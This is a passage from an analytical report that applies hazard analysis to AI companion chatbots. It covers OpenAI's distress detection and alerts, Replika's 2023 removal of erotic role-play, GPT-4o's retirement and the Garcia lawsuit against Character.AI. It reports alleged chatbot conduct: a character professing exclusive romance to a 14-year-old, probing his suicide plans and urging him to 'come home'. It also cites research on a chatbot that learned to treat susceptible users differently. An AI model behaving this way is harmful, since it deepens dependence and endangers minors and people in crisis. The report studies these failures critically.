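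The same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the message. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI now had estimates of both attachment and daily use, but it still had to decide whether a rise in daily use was a good sign.

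### Suicidal intent

Users often state suicidal thoughts plainly, but for years these messages usually reached only the chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to his parents' lawsuit, as reported in eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, he told ChatGPT that no one else knew about his suicide attempts. OpenAI had trained the model to respond to such messages with sympathy and a helpline number. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

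OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes a team that reviewed conversations about harming other people and could refer cases to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. It has since added two ways to alert people the user knows. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's can get alerts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. If a program detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a trained reviewer then decides whether to do so. OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour.

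Common Sense Media's tests suggest that the parental alerts can be much slower. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's, and disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. During weeks of testing on an older account before the August launch, one alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another three days after. After the launch, two alerts on a different account arrived within the hour.

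OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. It added this requirement to its help page only after reviewing a draft of the findings. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for longer. It infers that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one conversation is. Four alerts are too few to establish that, and the delay after linking could explain some of the missing alerts. Either way, a parent who links accounts because she is worried may not have working alerts that night.

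The tests also found that before the launch, 28% of ChatGPT's replies to prompts that called for crisis help ended with a question, often a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards only 2% did. Asking fewer questions gives a chatbot less feedback. Unless the user volunteers the information, it has to respond to a message about a deep cut without knowing whether the person is alone. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the drop. In one escalating conversation about hearing voices and not sleeping, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred.

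Collecting more reports doesn't help if nobody has time to read them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it must review.

### Life outside the app

The company doesn't know whether a user still sees friends, sleeps or goes to school unless the user mentions it. Family and friends may know these things without knowing about the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother had noticed her anxiety and poor sleep, but attributed them to job hunting. The Florida lawsuit against Character.AI similarly alleges that a 14-year-old told his chatbot things that his parents and therapist didn't know.

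No company could have supplied the information the mother had, and it would be alarming if one tried to collect it. People can get some of the missing information by asking. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of American teenagers said they had got emotional support from a chatbot, which is common enough for a doctor to ask about it alongside sleep and alcohol.

### Long conversations and what a transcript can show

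Even a company that reads every message can miss growing risk, because no single message may look alarming. In the viewpoint article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), mostly psychiatrists and other doctors, argue that risk often builds up over a long exchange, with no tipping point. A user may sleep less, see fewer people and think about little but the chatbot, while every reply passes a safety check. Morrin and colleagues compare checking only for unsafe replies to aiming an alcohol programme only at people who are visibly jaundiced.

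Most safety tests score one reply or a scripted exchange of about five turns. Morrin and colleagues note that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Some newer tests use 10, 12 or 40 turns, which is still about one evening's use of a companion app.

Long conversations also weaken the safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented. Companion chatbots are meant for long conversations, so this weakness would affect their most devoted users more than others.

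In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one chat into later ones. The company reports that safe responses improved by 39% in tests where signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several conversations, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so the improvement is hard to judge. The notes cover self-harm and harm to others but not emotional reliance, which may take the longest to show.

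Morrin and colleagues also object that even a program that read years of messages perfectly could misjudge a user's state of mind, because two people can write nearly the same words in very different states. Psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say least. Morrin and colleagues propose studying the person as well as the text. Researchers could ask people after a conversation how certain they feel and how strong the urge to continue is, and find out later how they slept. Clinicians could report suspected cases, and patients could donate transcripts for researchers to link to health records. This would give researchers denominators for calculating rates, which anecdotes can't supply. The article reports no experiment, but its argument about transcripts rests on ordinary clinical experience and seems hard to dispute.

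### How many people, and how many false alarms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of how often distress appears. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at about that time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
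| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the numbers may change materially as its methods improve. The numbers are based on what people wrote, so they leave out people in trouble who didn't write about it and include some who were never in danger. They don't show that ChatGPT caused these problems. The share of users with heightened attachment would presumably be much higher on a service that sells attachment.

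OpenAI seems not to have updated these rates. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimates of distress, nor does the May 2026 post on safety summaries. Common Sense Media puts the total at over a billion by September 2026. If the rates held, each of the first two groups would now contain about 1.5 million people a week.

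Rare conditions are hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15% are at acute risk. Its detector finds 90% of those people (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The two detector rates are invented for the example.

| | At acute risk | Not at acute risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
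| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or about 12%. The detector is accurate on both at-risk and safe users, but there are 666 safe users for every one at risk, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than true ones. To make half its flags right, the service would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.14% without missing more at-risk users. If the detector ran every week and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 41% of safe users at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably wrongly flag the same people, such as crime novelists, repeatedly.

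The detector in the example would flag 1.1% of users, but OpenAI measured 0.15%, so its method must be more precise or corrected for false alarms. The company still says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. There are about 7.4 false alarms for every person correctly flagged, so acting on a flag is worthwhile if the good it does for one person at risk outweighs the harm it does to 7.4 others.

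A gentle response does little harm if the user turns out not to be in distress. If the chatbot asks whether the user is safe, drops the role-play for a few minutes and offers a helpline, a novelist working on a scene will be briefly annoyed and carry on. But Common Sense Media worries that teenagers will stop reading such messages if they appear constantly. ChatGPT for Teens gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder, although experts judged that none of the 30 called for them.

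Calling the police, locking the account or telling a parent is riskier. One of the test characters was a girl who lived with an abusive father, and an alert to him could have put her in danger. Locking a dependent user out would cause H-3, the abrupt loss of the companion. Even refusing to continue the conversation may do harm. Morrin and colleagues point out that abrupt endings are associated with worse outcomes in psychotherapy and can interrupt recovery on crisis lines, although nobody has shown the same for chatbots.

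Human review of the flags can justify a stronger response. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the true flags and dismissed 90% of the false ones, about 55% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the service would miss 285 people at risk instead of 150. Reviewers who read the same transcript as the program are also likely to repeat some of its mistakes. Trusted Contact uses this two-stage process. For parental alerts, OpenAI has said it would rather send an occasional false alarm than stay silent, which is reasonable for most families but dangerous for a few.

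### The privacy objection

Detecting users' age, dependence or distress means analysing conversations that they may regard as more private than a diary. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that people already read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. A program that infers age or vulnerability goes further by creating new information about the user, such as "probably 14" or "probably suicidal", that they never chose to record.

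A company could misuse a label that identifies lonely people, because it would help a marketing team as much as a safety team. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to treat susceptible users differently without anyone asking it to. A label can also outlast the company's good intentions, as the dispute over children's chat logs in Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests.

Alerting others can also make users less safe. People may confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone, and some would stop if they thought it might. The woman in NPR's story had a therapist but confided only in ChatGPT. If she had expected it to alert her parents, she might have told nobody.

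Defenders of detection can reply that companies already store and analyse these conversations to train models and raise engagement, so it is odd to invoke privacy only when the purpose is safety. This is a good answer to a company that declines to analyse them for safety, but it doesn't reassure a user who objects to both kinds of analysis.

Many safeguards need little new information about users. A company can count a user's total hours without reading messages, and it can measure dependence across a whole service with an anonymous survey. A chatbot can respond to suicidal intent within the conversation without reporting it to anyone. When information has to go beyond the conversation, the company can limit it. OpenAI says that it keeps safety summaries only for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, and that a Trusted Contact gets a general reason for concern but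 no transcript. Because these are promises about internal practice, users need some outside check that the company keeps them. They also need a rule that such data never reaches the teams responsible for advertising or engagement.

Asking for consent answers part of the objection but leaves out some of the people who most need help. Adults have to name a Trusted Contact, which someone who has lost touch with everybody cannot do. Teenagers can choose not to link to a parent's account, or unlink it at any time. Consent also requires the user to know what the service does. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, on a 16-year-old's account with parental alerts switched on, ChatGPT told the user that it would not contact their parents.

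## Replika's 2023 feature removal as an unsafe control action

Luka had no age checks on Replika before February 2023, and there is no public sign that it measured how many users depended on the app. It then made a change that affected children and adults, casual and dependent users, all at once.

### From romance for sale to removal

Replika had about 2 million users in early 2023, 250,000 of whom paid, according to Tong's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Reuters, March 2023). A $69.99 annual subscription let users make the chatbot a romantic partner and have voice calls with it.

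Two of Replika's former and current leaders disagree about how far the company also sold sex. Artem Rodichev, its former head of AI, told Tong that sexting and role-play were part of the business model, and that the company emphasised them more once it saw that they could raise subscriptions. Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive, denied luring users with promises of sex. She said Replika had advertised "NSFW" (not suitable for work) pictures during a short experiment with "hot selfies", but that she didn't consider the pictures sexual because the characters weren't fully naked. Neither is a neutral witness, since Kuyda ran Replika and Rodichev was by then running another chatbot company, but Kuyda acknowledged the adverts herself.

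On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy, which meant blocking Replika there. The authority cited press reports that the app gave "minors and emotionally fragile people" access to sexually inappropriate content.

At about the same time, erotic role-play stopped working worldwide, without warning from Luka. Users who tried to begin a scene got a polite reply suggesting something both the user and the chatbot would be comfortable with. One of these users was Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver who had spent three years with a character called Lily Rose and had "married" her in the app. He told Tong that the worst part was the isolation, because he didn't know how to tell anyone he was grieving.

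In late March, about seven weeks after the removal, Kuyda announced on Facebook that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. Tong quotes her as writing that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" for many users. People who had joined later did not get the option, but Kuyda promised them a separate romance app, which Luka would develop with psychologists and relationship experts. Butterworth switched the old Lily Rose back on at three in the morning and was delighted, but soon worried that the developers would neglect her as an obsolete model.

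*AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, summarises the Italian data protection authority's final decision of 10 April 2025, which fined Luka €5 million. The authority found that until 2 February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had published an inadequate privacy policy, and had no way of verifying users' ages at registration or during use. It also found that Luka's newer age checks were still deficient in several respects. The authority ordered Luka to comply with data protection law and reserved the right to examine separately how the company handles data throughout the life of its AI model.

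### Why Luka acted worldwide

Kuyda told Tong that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian order or investor pressure. She said she felt a need to set safety and ethical standards proactively, and wanted to limit Replika to "PG-13 romance".

Later accounts tend to connect the removal with Italy. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) says the update followed the Italian authority's concerns about minors, and Do and colleagues classify it as a response to outside regulatory or legal pressure. The timing makes this plausible, but the order covered only Italy, and Luka could have withdrawn from there and left companions elsewhere unchanged. Perhaps Luka, a small company, preferred to maintain one version of its product, or expected other regulators to copy Italy.

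The cut-off date for getting the old version back slightly favours Kuyda's account. It was 1 February, two days before the authority announced its order. If the change began on that date, Luka must have planned it before the order became public. However, the authority had already done some preliminary fact-finding, so Luka may have known that action was coming. It may also have chosen the first of the month for convenience.

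The evidence about investors is circumstantial. A venture capitalist told Tong that many leading firms avoid businesses such as pornography to protect their reputations. Tong also reports that Character.AI had recently removed pornographic content and soon afterwards raised more than $200 million, although the company says it never supported such content. Two of Replika's board members, both from venture capital firms, did not answer Tong's questions.

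Italy's order probably affected at least the timing, and Kuyda may have wanted the change anyway. The unsafe control action (UCA) is the same whether Luka was thinking of regulators, investors or ethics, because the feature disappeared just as suddenly for users. The motive matters more for working out what would have prevented the action.

### A companion that seemed to be someone else

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied the removal. They attribute users' reactions to "identity discontinuity", the feeling that the companion is no longer the same individual, which leads users to mourn the one they lost.

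In an initial survey, Replika users rated the chatbot above a close friend for closeness, support and relationship satisfaction, and below only a close family member. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so they may have been more reclusive than most people.

In another survey, 120 Replika users rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn permanently losing different things. Replika scored 64, below a pet at 75 but above a favourite game character at 55 and a favourite brand at 47. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favourite app as to lose Replika, but to mourn Replika more, which suggests that the mourning scores measured more than annoyance at losing a good product. However, Replika's chief executive helped to post the survey on the company's official forums, so respondents were probably keener on Replika than most users.

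To study the removal itself, the researchers collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika's Reddit communities from January and February 2023. They compared posts from before and after 3 February, using software to label each post's sentiment.

| Posts per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 93 | 374 |
| Negative | 23 | 141 |
| Positive | 24 | 60 |

The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal. Over the same weeks of 2022 it fell by one point, so the time of year doesn't explain the rise. The negative share also fell by four points after Replika launched its Ask Replika feature in June 2023, so users don't seem to object to every update.

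Posts containing mental health terms increased from 4 to 63, still under 1% of the total, while posts mentioning refunds increased from 3 to 321. Someone who feels that a partner has died may also want their money back, so a post about refunds can also reflect distress.

Boles describes the published version of the study, which adds ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025 and covers 54,861 posts. The study compares the thirty days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in Replika's communities and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT's. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health.

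In both versions, about 38% of Replika posts were negative after the removal, but the share before it differs. The daily averages in the earlier version imply about 25%, almost twice the published figure. The finding that the share rose looks reliable, but the size of the rise seems to depend heavily on how researchers select and classify posts.

Sentiment classifiers also mislabel posts. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 tied it to the total loss of the companion. Posts labelled joyful increased after the removal too, but many were jokes, irony, fond memories or ways round the filter. In Do and colleagues' comparison of disruptions, changes that removed part of a relationship were followed by more emotionally intense grief language, but also by language with a more positive tone, which nostalgia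 might partly explain.

The sample is a larger problem than the software. People who post in a Replika forum are probably more involved than the average user, and a fourfold increase in posts suggests the removal drew in people who hadn't been posting before. Users who deleted the app without complaint would hardly appear in the data. News of the Italian order may also have upset some people independently of the removal.

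Grief is also not the same as dependence. H-3 concerns dependent users who abruptly lose the companion or its character, whereas the study mostly measured attachment, mood and loss. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 systematic review, adds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder. The posts by people who said they couldn't cope come closest to H-3, but nobody assessed those people.

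### Can restoring the companion undo the harm?

According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbot relationships, De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed users shortly after the removal. Those who perceived a change in the chatbot's identity reported more mourning and worse mental health. Because users who were already depressed might perceive a bigger change, the researchers ran experiments as well.

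In one experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, while others read that nothing had changed. Within each group, some also read that they could return to the original companion. The table gives their average expected mourning on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the original |
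|---|---|---|
| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

People whose companion had changed expected to mourn less if they could restore the original, but still far more than people whose companion hadn't changed. The option to restore slightly increased expected mourning among people whose companion hadn't changed, perhaps because they suspected that the company was hiding something.

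In another experiment, with 302 users, even improvements led people to expect some mourning. Better language skills raised the mourning score from 14 to 21. A companion so capable that it could be in love with more than 600 other users raised it to 40. So a team that tests only whether a new model is more capable could release an upgrade that some users experience as a loss.

These experiments provide causal evidence about how people think they would react. They can't show how long real mourning lasts, or whether restoring a companion after seven weeks helps as much as promising to do so on the first day. Kuyda's offer in March resembled the option in the experiment, but it came long after users had seen the change for themselves.

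### Three unsafe control actions

| | Unsafe control action | How it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Luka's leadership removes a relationship feature from attached users without notice or transition | The controller gives it | H-3: a dependent user abruptly loses the companion or its character |
| R2 | Luka explains the change and offers support only after users have lost the feature | It comes too late | H-3 |
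| R3 | Luka provides no age check before February 2023, while the app allows sexual role-play | The controller does not give it | H-4: a minor is in sexual or romantic role-play |

R1 refers to attached users because Luka had no evident way to tell which attached users were dependent. Removing the feature is unsafe only when the user is attached, not when the user is a child.

A loss scenario for R1 starts with a false process model, in which the company's leaders see erotic role-play as unwanted, peripheral content and so expect its removal to work like a stricter filter. Kuyda's remarks to Tong fit this scenario. She said that users were never meant to get so involved and had found ways to have conversations Replika "wasn't originally built for".

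The change seems to have gone well beyond explicit scenes. Free users, who never had erotic role-play, also complained that their Replikas' personalities had changed, and Kuyda later acknowledged that users had felt the personality was gone. The company had information that should have raised doubts, because its subscribers had paid for a feature that made the chatbot their partner, though leaders could have read those payments purely as revenue. Kuyda made her remarks after the outcry, when she had reason to play down the company's part, so they are weak evidence of what she believed in January. She may have understood users' attachment and decided that speed mattered more.

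In a likely scenario for R2, nobody at Luka expected users to grieve, so nobody prepared for it. Do and colleagues found neither adequate advance communication nor any qualifying help with the transition. After 3 February, there was plenty of feedback, but it was easy to misread. Five times as many posts mentioned refunds as used mental health terms, so a manager skimming the forums could have concluded that customers were angry about a paid feature.

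During those weeks, Butterworth saw Lily Rose briefly return to her old self before turning cold again, which he attributed to updates. If he was right, engineers were feeding the hope of a reversal, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues found can keep users stuck. Luka may also have recognised the grief early but not dared to restore sexual content while the Italian case was open.

For R3, Luka's managers may have assumed that no minors were using the app because the company had declared them excluded. With no age check, they would have received little evidence to the contrary. Or they may have suspected that minors were using Replika but avoided age checks because these put off paying adults. The EDPB notice gives no reason for the lack of checks.

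R3 may also have contributed to R1. If a company can't tell children from adults, the only quick way to get every child out of sexual role-play is to remove it for everyone. With working age checks, Luka could have removed the feature for minors immediately and given adults several weeks' notice. These checks would have made no difference if Kuyda, as she says, wanted the feature gone for adults too. Even if R1 to R3 explain what happened, a team might not have been able to identify them before launch.

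### What the Italian authority knew

The Italian authority was also a controller, and it may have lacked feedback about dependent users. It began its investigation on its own initiative, after press reports and some preliminary fact-finding. The phrase "emotionally fragile people" shows that it knew of reports about vulnerable adults, but its concern was that Replika's content might harm them. It is unclear whether it also considered that losing Replika might harm them.

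A block takes away the whole companion, so dependent users in Italy stood to lose more than those in countries where Replika removed only the role-play. The Reddit studies don't report on Italian users separately, so there is no good evidence of how the block affected them.

Some facts suggest that the authority lacked feedback. Luka may have had no count of dependent users to give it, and the findings in the EDPB notice cover legal grounds, privacy information and age checks and don't mention dependence or withdrawal. But Laestadius and colleagues had already published their study of dependent Replika users, and the forums were open to anyone. The authority may have known about such users and decided that protecting children couldn't wait, or it may have wanted a gentler measure but seen no way to impose one under data protection law. In either case, better feedback would probably not have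 changed its decision.

A later case in China suggests that knowing about dependence isn't enough to prevent harm. In July 2026, a central government policy banning AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" took effect. According to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), some users then described an "emotional void". The officials who wrote the policy knew that people could become dependent on chatbots, but a rule against causing dependence can still hurt people who are already dependent unless it also covers how companies should withdraw the service.

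The Italian authority can't fairly be blamed for R1 outside Italy. Its order didn't require Luka to change companions for users in other countries, and officials had little reason to expect that Luka would.

### GPT-4o and Character.AI's under-18s

Luka's lack of notice was not unusual. Do and colleagues examined 30 disruptions and judged that companies gave adequate advance information for only 10. Users had more warning, more time or a way to regain what they had lost in three later withdrawals and in the closure of Soulmate, another companion app.

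| Withdrawal | Notice | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | Old version restored for earlier users after about seven weeks |
| Soulmate, whole service | About a week | No qualifying help |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance | GPT-4o restored as an option after protests |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for under-18s, late 2025 | Announced in October for late November | Two-hour daily limit before the ban |
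| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI set a date in advance | GPT-4o had remained as an option since the protests |

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it cut most users off from GPT-4o. Boles treats this change as announced, unlike Replika's, but users who hear about a new model may not realise that the old one is about to disappear. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes the protests that followed under the hashtag #Keep4o. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 of the posts and found that users were grieving as people do for a friend who has died. Some also objected because they relied on GPT-4o for practical tasks, and their view of the change depended partly on whether OpenAI left them a choice.

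Negative posts increased by 13 points in ChatGPT's communities, compared with 25 in Replika's. OpenAI had publicized its change in advance, but Boles attributes the difference to Replika being designed for intimate relationships. Most people in ChatGPT forums presumably weren't using it as a companion.

OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's final retirement for 13 February 2026. *Abrupt Termination*, a clinician's blog post, confirms that it happened that month and quotes a woman who couldn't eat or sleep because "someone I love is being taken away". A single post can't show whether the extra months made the loss easier for most users, and they may have made it harder for some. After OpenAI reversed its first decision, users had good reason to think that protest could reverse the second, and believing that a loss is reversible seems to keep people stuck. Offering to restore a companion may work better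 if the company intends to keep the companion available.

Character.AI's withdrawal was the most gradual in the table. The company first restricted romantic and mature conversations in its service for teenagers, then set a daily time limit, and finally ended open-ended chat for them. But the limit and the ban came within a few weeks of each other in autumn 2025, and some teenagers were still very distressed. Setting a limit before a ban might give a dependent teenager time to call a friend, or it might only prolong their dread of losing the chatbot. The company was dealing with H-4 as well as H-3, so a slower schedule would also have carried risks for minors.

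### Is gradual withdrawal safer?

*No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of warning users. In its experiment, a warning before the interaction ended had large effects, reducing feelings of loss by 1.55 standard deviations among people who had formed a strong one-sided bond with the AI and by 0.81 among the others. The warning also had no negative commercial impact, which removes one reason for not giving it. But ending an interaction in an experiment is very different from ending a three-year relationship, and a sudden end with a warning is still not a gradual withdrawal.

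Soulmate's closure shows the limits of advance notice. Its users had about a week's warning and could say goodbye. Scientific American reports that Jaime Banks, who studied the closure, still heard people express deep grief, though they knew the chatbot wasn't a person. Many of the 58 people in her study tried to recreate their companion on another platform. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have felt worse without the warning.

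Do and colleagues' comparison of 19 disruptions gives more support for offering practical help than for giving notice. When companies provided no help with the transition, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose about 49% more at the start of the change than when they did (plausible range 7% to 108%). Lack of notice made no detectable difference to the immediate reaction. Depressive language seemed to grow about 1.4% a day faster afterwards when companies had given no notice, but the range for that estimate includes zero.

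None of the four risk factors in that study measures whether a company withdrew the companion gradually. The statistical model also allows only one starting date for each disruption, so it can't separate the effects of an announcement, a daily limit and a final ban. The study tracks communities for only 14 days after that date. A well-planned two-month withdrawal would therefore be hard to assess this way.

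Some evidence supports warning users and giving them practical help, but nobody has shown that gradual withdrawal is safer than a clear end date combined with both. Poonsiriwong and colleagues reported in February 2026 that no platform had yet built a deliberate ending for its companions, which helps explain the lack of evidence. A company that has already decided to retire an adult companion could help fill this gap by randomly assigning users to a fixed end date or a gradual reduction, offering everyone the same support, and tracking their loneliness and suicidal thoughts for several months afterwards.

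## The Character.AI cases: the control loops in the court record

Luka put dependent users at risk by taking away their companion. In the best-documented case against Character.AI, the company kept the companion running for ten months, and then adults who didn't know about the user's attachment cut off access to the companion.

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in Orlando, Florida, on 28 February 2024, aged 14. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), quotes his chats and his journal. On 21 May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case to proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025).

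In that order, the court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as American courts do when they decide whether a case may proceed. The parties settled before trial, so the account of Setzer's life and use of the app is his mother's, and no court has found it to be true.

### Ten months of control actions and feedback

| Date | Control action | Feedback it produced | Where the feedback went |
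|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Character.AI admits Setzer, who has just turned 14, to an app rated for ages 12 and over | He mentions his age in chats | The model |
| May to August 2023 | Characters reply with romantic and sexual role-play | He keeps coming back | Character.AI's servers |
| | | He withdraws, leaves the basketball team and is tired in class | His parents and teachers |
| Late 2023 | Character.AI offers a subscription at $9.99 a month | He pays with the card he uses for school snacks | Character.AI |
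| November and December 2023 | A therapist recommends less social media | Five sessions, in which the therapist does not learn about the app | The therapist |
| January 2024 | Character.AI emails him about a new voice feature | He starts using it, Garcia believes | Character.AI |
| 23 February 2024 | His parents take his phone until the end of the school year | He seems calm | His parents |
| | | He writes that he can't stop thinking about a character | His journal |
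| 28 February 2024 | The character urges him to come home to it | His last messages | The model and Character.AI's servers |

The company's servers held his messages, hours of use and payments, while his parents and teachers saw that he was late, tired and losing interest in sport. Neither set of signs looked unusual on its own, because companies don't worry about subscribers who come back every day and plenty of 14-year-olds are tired and moody. His messages about suicide were alarming by themselves, but nothing in the complaint suggests that anyone at the company read them before he died.

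The app's age rating was the one control that linked the company to the parents. Parents can set a phone to block apps rated above a certain age. The complaint alleges that Character.AI got its rating of 12 and over by misrepresenting the app, and that this rating let the app past some of these parental controls. The company raised the rating to 17 around July 2024. One-star reviews then appeared from younger users who could no longer get in, which suggests that the higher rating kept some minors out and that some of them lost their companions without warning.

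### Five unsafe control actions

The unsafe control actions below follow from the allegations, so they are only as reliable as the complaint. Calling an action unsafe does not mean that whoever took it was careless.

| | Unsafe control action | How it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The model professes exclusive romantic attachment to a minor | The controller gives it | H-1: reliance grows while other support shrinks; H-4: a minor is in sexual or romantic role-play |
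| C2 | The model continues role-play after a user voices suicidal thoughts | It lasts too long | H-2: a user in crisis stays in a conversation that does not connect them to help |
| C3 | The company offers the app to users of 12 and over without effective limits on age or use | The controller gives it | H-1, H-4 |
| C4 | The company promotes more immersive features to a user whose use is escalating | The controller gives it | H-1 |
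| C5 | Adults cut off access at once when the user is deeply attached to a character | The controller gives it | H-3: a dependent user abruptly loses the companion |

C1 comes from an exchange reproduced in the court's order. A character based on Daenerys Targaryen, from the television series *Game of Thrones*, asks Setzer to stay faithful to it and not to entertain the romantic or sexual interest of other women. The request is romantic (H-4) and also discourages him from getting close to a girl at school (part of H-1).

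The reply was competent as fiction, since a jealous queen suits the genre. Setzer was writing as one of several personas he had invented, and in his previous message he had offered to do anything for the character. A model that represents the conversation as a love story will continue the love story. But according to the complaint, the model also had his age, because he had mentioned it in chats. If so, the system received this feedback but had no rule connecting it to what the characters could say. The company never explained how its "closed-loop strategy" used people's chats, so it isn't known whether training had also rewarded possessive replies.

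The chats are imperfect evidence because users could edit a character's replies, and some of the chats Garcia recovered are labelled "edited". Her lawyers say they can't tell the original wording of those replies. They believe the unlabelled screenshots in the complaint are unaltered.

C2 is the most serious of the five. The complaint alleges that after Setzer told the Daenerys character about suicidal thoughts, it brought up the subject repeatedly, asked whether he had a plan, and dismissed the doubts he expressed. A crisis worker would also ask about a plan, but could act on the answer. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that the platform had no mechanism to notify an adult, and that the chatbot never told her son to talk to a human who could help. On her account, the chatbot asked for critical information but had no safe control action to take in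 response.

A designer could still have had reasons to keep characters in role. Characters in fiction often talk about dying, and a chatbot that stopped the story each time would annoy many writers who were in no danger. The last exchange was also ambiguous. Setzer asked what would happen if he could come home right away, and in a story about separated lovers "home" might be a place in the plot. A filter that checked only that message could easily have let it through. His earlier messages were explicit and gave the company a much better chance to act.

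C3 belongs to the company's leaders. The complaint says that Character.AI had no barrier to minors, such as asking users to confirm that they were 18. In June 2024, Garcia's lawyers had a tester open an account as a 13-year-old and create a character with written instructions never to kiss anyone or be sexual. After a few exchanges, the character kissed the tester. The tests lasted about two hours and the lawyers chose which results to show, but the example suggests that neither a stated age nor a character's description reliably prevented romance.

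The founders could have seen open access as the right way to launch a new technology. Noam Shazeer, the chief executive, said in an interview that the company wanted to get the product to customers quickly and "let people figure out what it's good for". If the founders thought of it as an entertainment app with rules against explicit content, they may have seen no more need for an age check than for a puzzle game. But they had more warning than most, because Google had refused in 2021 to release the chatbot they built there. In control terms, Shazeer planned to learn from feedback after launch, but a count of satisfied users would not have shown the company which of them were becoming dependent.

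The evidence for C4 is thin. In November 2023, Character.AI gave subscribers Character Voice, a feature that let characters speak. Garcia infers from the emails in January that her son used it. The complaint doesn't show that the company offered it to him because he was chatting more. It seems to have offered the feature to paying customers first, as software companies often do, though people who pay are also likely to be among the most attached. The company needed the money, since the complaint estimates that it spent $30 million a month and had about 139,000 subscribers, who would have brought in roughly $1.4 million.

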